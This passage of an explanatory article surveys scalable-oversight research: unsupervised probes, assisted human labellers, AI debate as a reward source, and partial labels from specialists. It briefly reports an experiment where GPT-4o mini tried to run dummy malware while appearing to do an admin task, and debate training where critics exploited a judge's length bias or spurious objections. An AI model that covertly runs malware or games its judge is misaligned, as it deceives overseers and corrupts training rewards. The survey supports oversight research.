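- Statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched it better than they matched correctness. When the prompt asked about correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better, except with a method that combined many probes.
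- Comments from a news site could be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. When the prompt asked about explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

The second challenge was unbalanced data. A developer who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless examples and may not know which ones are harmful. The researchers took sequences of ten commands from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4o mini either did a system administrator's task honestly or tried to run dummy malware while appearing to do it. They made the training data 50%, 99% or 100% safe. A method's score was the chance that it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

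With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never saw the unbalanced data, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same team, notes that scores were already low with balanced data because of salient features such as length.

Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On maths, two of the unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right. The first result surprised the researchers and suggests that nobody can yet predict when these methods will fail.

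The third challenge was questions with no correct answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. The ideal is near 100%, and a method that treats both kinds alike gets 50%. Every method that worked without labels from the hard task got less than 60%, even though some were good at the maths. If the average score is the same for maths and politics, a figure below 60% means that the political scores are spread more than 80% as widely as the maths scores. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS failed differently, by separating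 maths questions from political ones.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and mixing unsupervised training with training on easy labels. Both sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably.

None of the tested methods involved fine-tuning, so the baseline could have done better or worse. On the professor test, its result would depend on the labellers. Suppose they are 70% accurate and ignore the professor, who is right half the time. The correct rule then matches 70% of their labels and "agree with the professor" matches 50%, so the correct rule fits even these noisy labels better. If the labellers instead side with the professor 80% of the time, whether or not the professor is right, the professor rule matches 80% of the labels and the correct rule matches 50%.

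The baseline would probably also have trouble with the other two challenges. When 99% of the data is safe, a labeller who marked everything safe would be 99% accurate but teach the model nothing about malware. On political questions, labellers would probably give their own opinions, and fine-tuning would teach the model to treat the majority view as fact unless labellers could answer "neither". Adding the baseline to these tests, with labels from real people, would be cheap and more informative than another comparison on standard benchmarks.

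### People with an unreliable assistant

A developer can also help people give better labels. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest version of this, letting people chat with a language model before they answered. The model had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes. Four people answered 100 of the specialised exam questions, and four others answered 100 of the timed questions about long stories.

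| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, by weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| The model, with its best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

One person with the assistant did better than both the model and four unaided people voting together. So even if an assisted label took four times as long as an unaided one, it would be better value, ignoring the cost of running the model.

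People learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long arguments. They asked about each answer choice separately and restarted the conversation in between to spot contradictions. On the story questions, they asked for quotations, which they could check.

However, some of the remaining errors came from the assistant. People sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and when the group was 99% confident in an answer to an exam question, it was right only 81% of the time. Voting removed about 21% of the exam errors that people made alone but only 11% of those they made with the assistant, which suggests that the assistant made their errors more alike. On the story questions, voting removed 3% of the errors people made alone and 40% of those they made with the assistant, perhaps because they could check the assistant's claims against the text. These percentages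 are rough because each task had only 100 questions.

A model trained on the assisted labels could easily learn mistakes that a related model had suggested to the labellers, but Bowman and colleagues did not test this. They also showed people the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for, although people's accuracy barely improved as they answered more questions.

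### Debate as a source of labels

Most early experiments on debate measured whether it made judges more accurate than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) explains that the consultant usually argued for a randomly assigned answer. That makes consultancy a weak baseline, since half the consultant's arguments may be for answers the model would have rejected.

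Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made a fairer comparison in May 2026. They wanted to know whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate labels for a stronger model's answers, which a developer could then use as rewards. In every condition one model, the proposer, chose its own answer. In the debates another model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. They compared four conditions:

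- The judge saw only the proposed answer, as in ordinary labelling by AI.
- The judge also read the proposer's defence of it (consultancy).
- The judge saw the answer and the critic's first response.
- The judge read a full debate with rebuttals.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with checkable answers. The scores below give equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

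| Task | Debater and judge | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
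| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |

Where debate helped, it lowered the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the judge's rate of rejecting right ones. Wrong approvals are the most harmful errors in reinforcement learning. Rebuttals added almost nothing to the benefit of the critic's first response. On the programming problems, consultancy still did worse than debate when it was given a second consultant to match debate's computation.

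Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points. In the two pairings where it failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. A human judge who is short of time might also summarise the critic's points instead of checking them.

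Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these labels, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary runs, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate runs, the model being trained also learned to write critiques, and its reward for a critique was the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not get.

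| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training on rewards from the judge alone and training on rewards based on correct answers. The judge solved 66.7% of the problems, so PGR as Burns and colleagues define it would be about 0.56 for the judge alone and 0.76 for debate. Without debate, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, but with debate it stayed near its peak for many more steps. This stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

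Some of that stability may come from debate involving less optimisation over the same number of steps. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The higher peak is harder to explain this way.

Debate also introduced a new way to exploit the judge. In early runs, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think models trained with debate would probably exploit the judge by default without such restrictions. They contrast their results with a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

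The judges in both the Elasky and Kenton studies were AI models, and the tasks had checkable answers, so neither study compares debate with human labels on work that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether debate and similar proposals would work on research tasks of this kind.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

To collect the partial labels that Yin and colleagues proposed in October 2025, a developer assigns each option in a multiple-choice question to one specialist. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether that option is the answer. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one option. If the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, and each question has K options, its estimated accuracy is

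A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Choosing the specialist at random makes this estimate correct on average, provided the specialists make no mistakes. Mistakes can change the estimate a lot, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With four options, if specialists rule out 11% of the model's answers instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 70% to 67%. With 16 options, the same one-point change would move it by 15 points.

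Partial labels are also much less informative when there are many options and the model is often wrong. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a developer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial ones, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the model was right about 22% of the time, so replacing one ordinary label takes about 65 partial ones. They estimated the model's accuracy at 26.6% from partial labels alone, 21.7% from ordinary labels and 22.6% from both combined. On medical abstracts, the three estimates were around 70% and within two points of each other.

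The researchers generated every partial label from the gold labels, without involving specialists, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists wrongly rule out the right answer. They also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better ways of combining prompts and model calls, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. They did not run the same search with ordinary noisy labels, so the improvement may come from the search itself.

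### How the rivals compare

The alternative with the best evidence at equal cost is to buy some good labels, as Mallen and Belrose did, though their weak labels came from a small model and not from people. The other rivals have no full comparison of this kind:

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes about errors | Tested against the baseline at equal cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline | Many unreliable labels on the hard task | Errors are mostly random, or harder to learn than the truth | – |
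| Training on easy questions | Reliable labels on easier questions | Easy labels are mostly right, and what the model learns from them still applies to hard questions | Partly. Hase and colleagues varied cost and error rate separately, with artificial errors and few examples |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Unlabelled examples and a capable base model | Truth is more salient to the model than popular errors or other features | No |
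| People with an assistant | An assistant and more of each labeller's time | People can catch most of the assistant's mistakes | For label accuracy only, and roughly. Bowman and colleagues trained no model on the labels |
| Debate | A critic better than the judge, and a judge who checks its claims | A critic can expose wrong answers without misleading the judge | No. The comparisons used AI judges, not human labels |
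| Specialists who rule answers out | A fixed list of options and an expert for each | Experts never rule out the right answer | No. Yin and colleagues simulated the experts |
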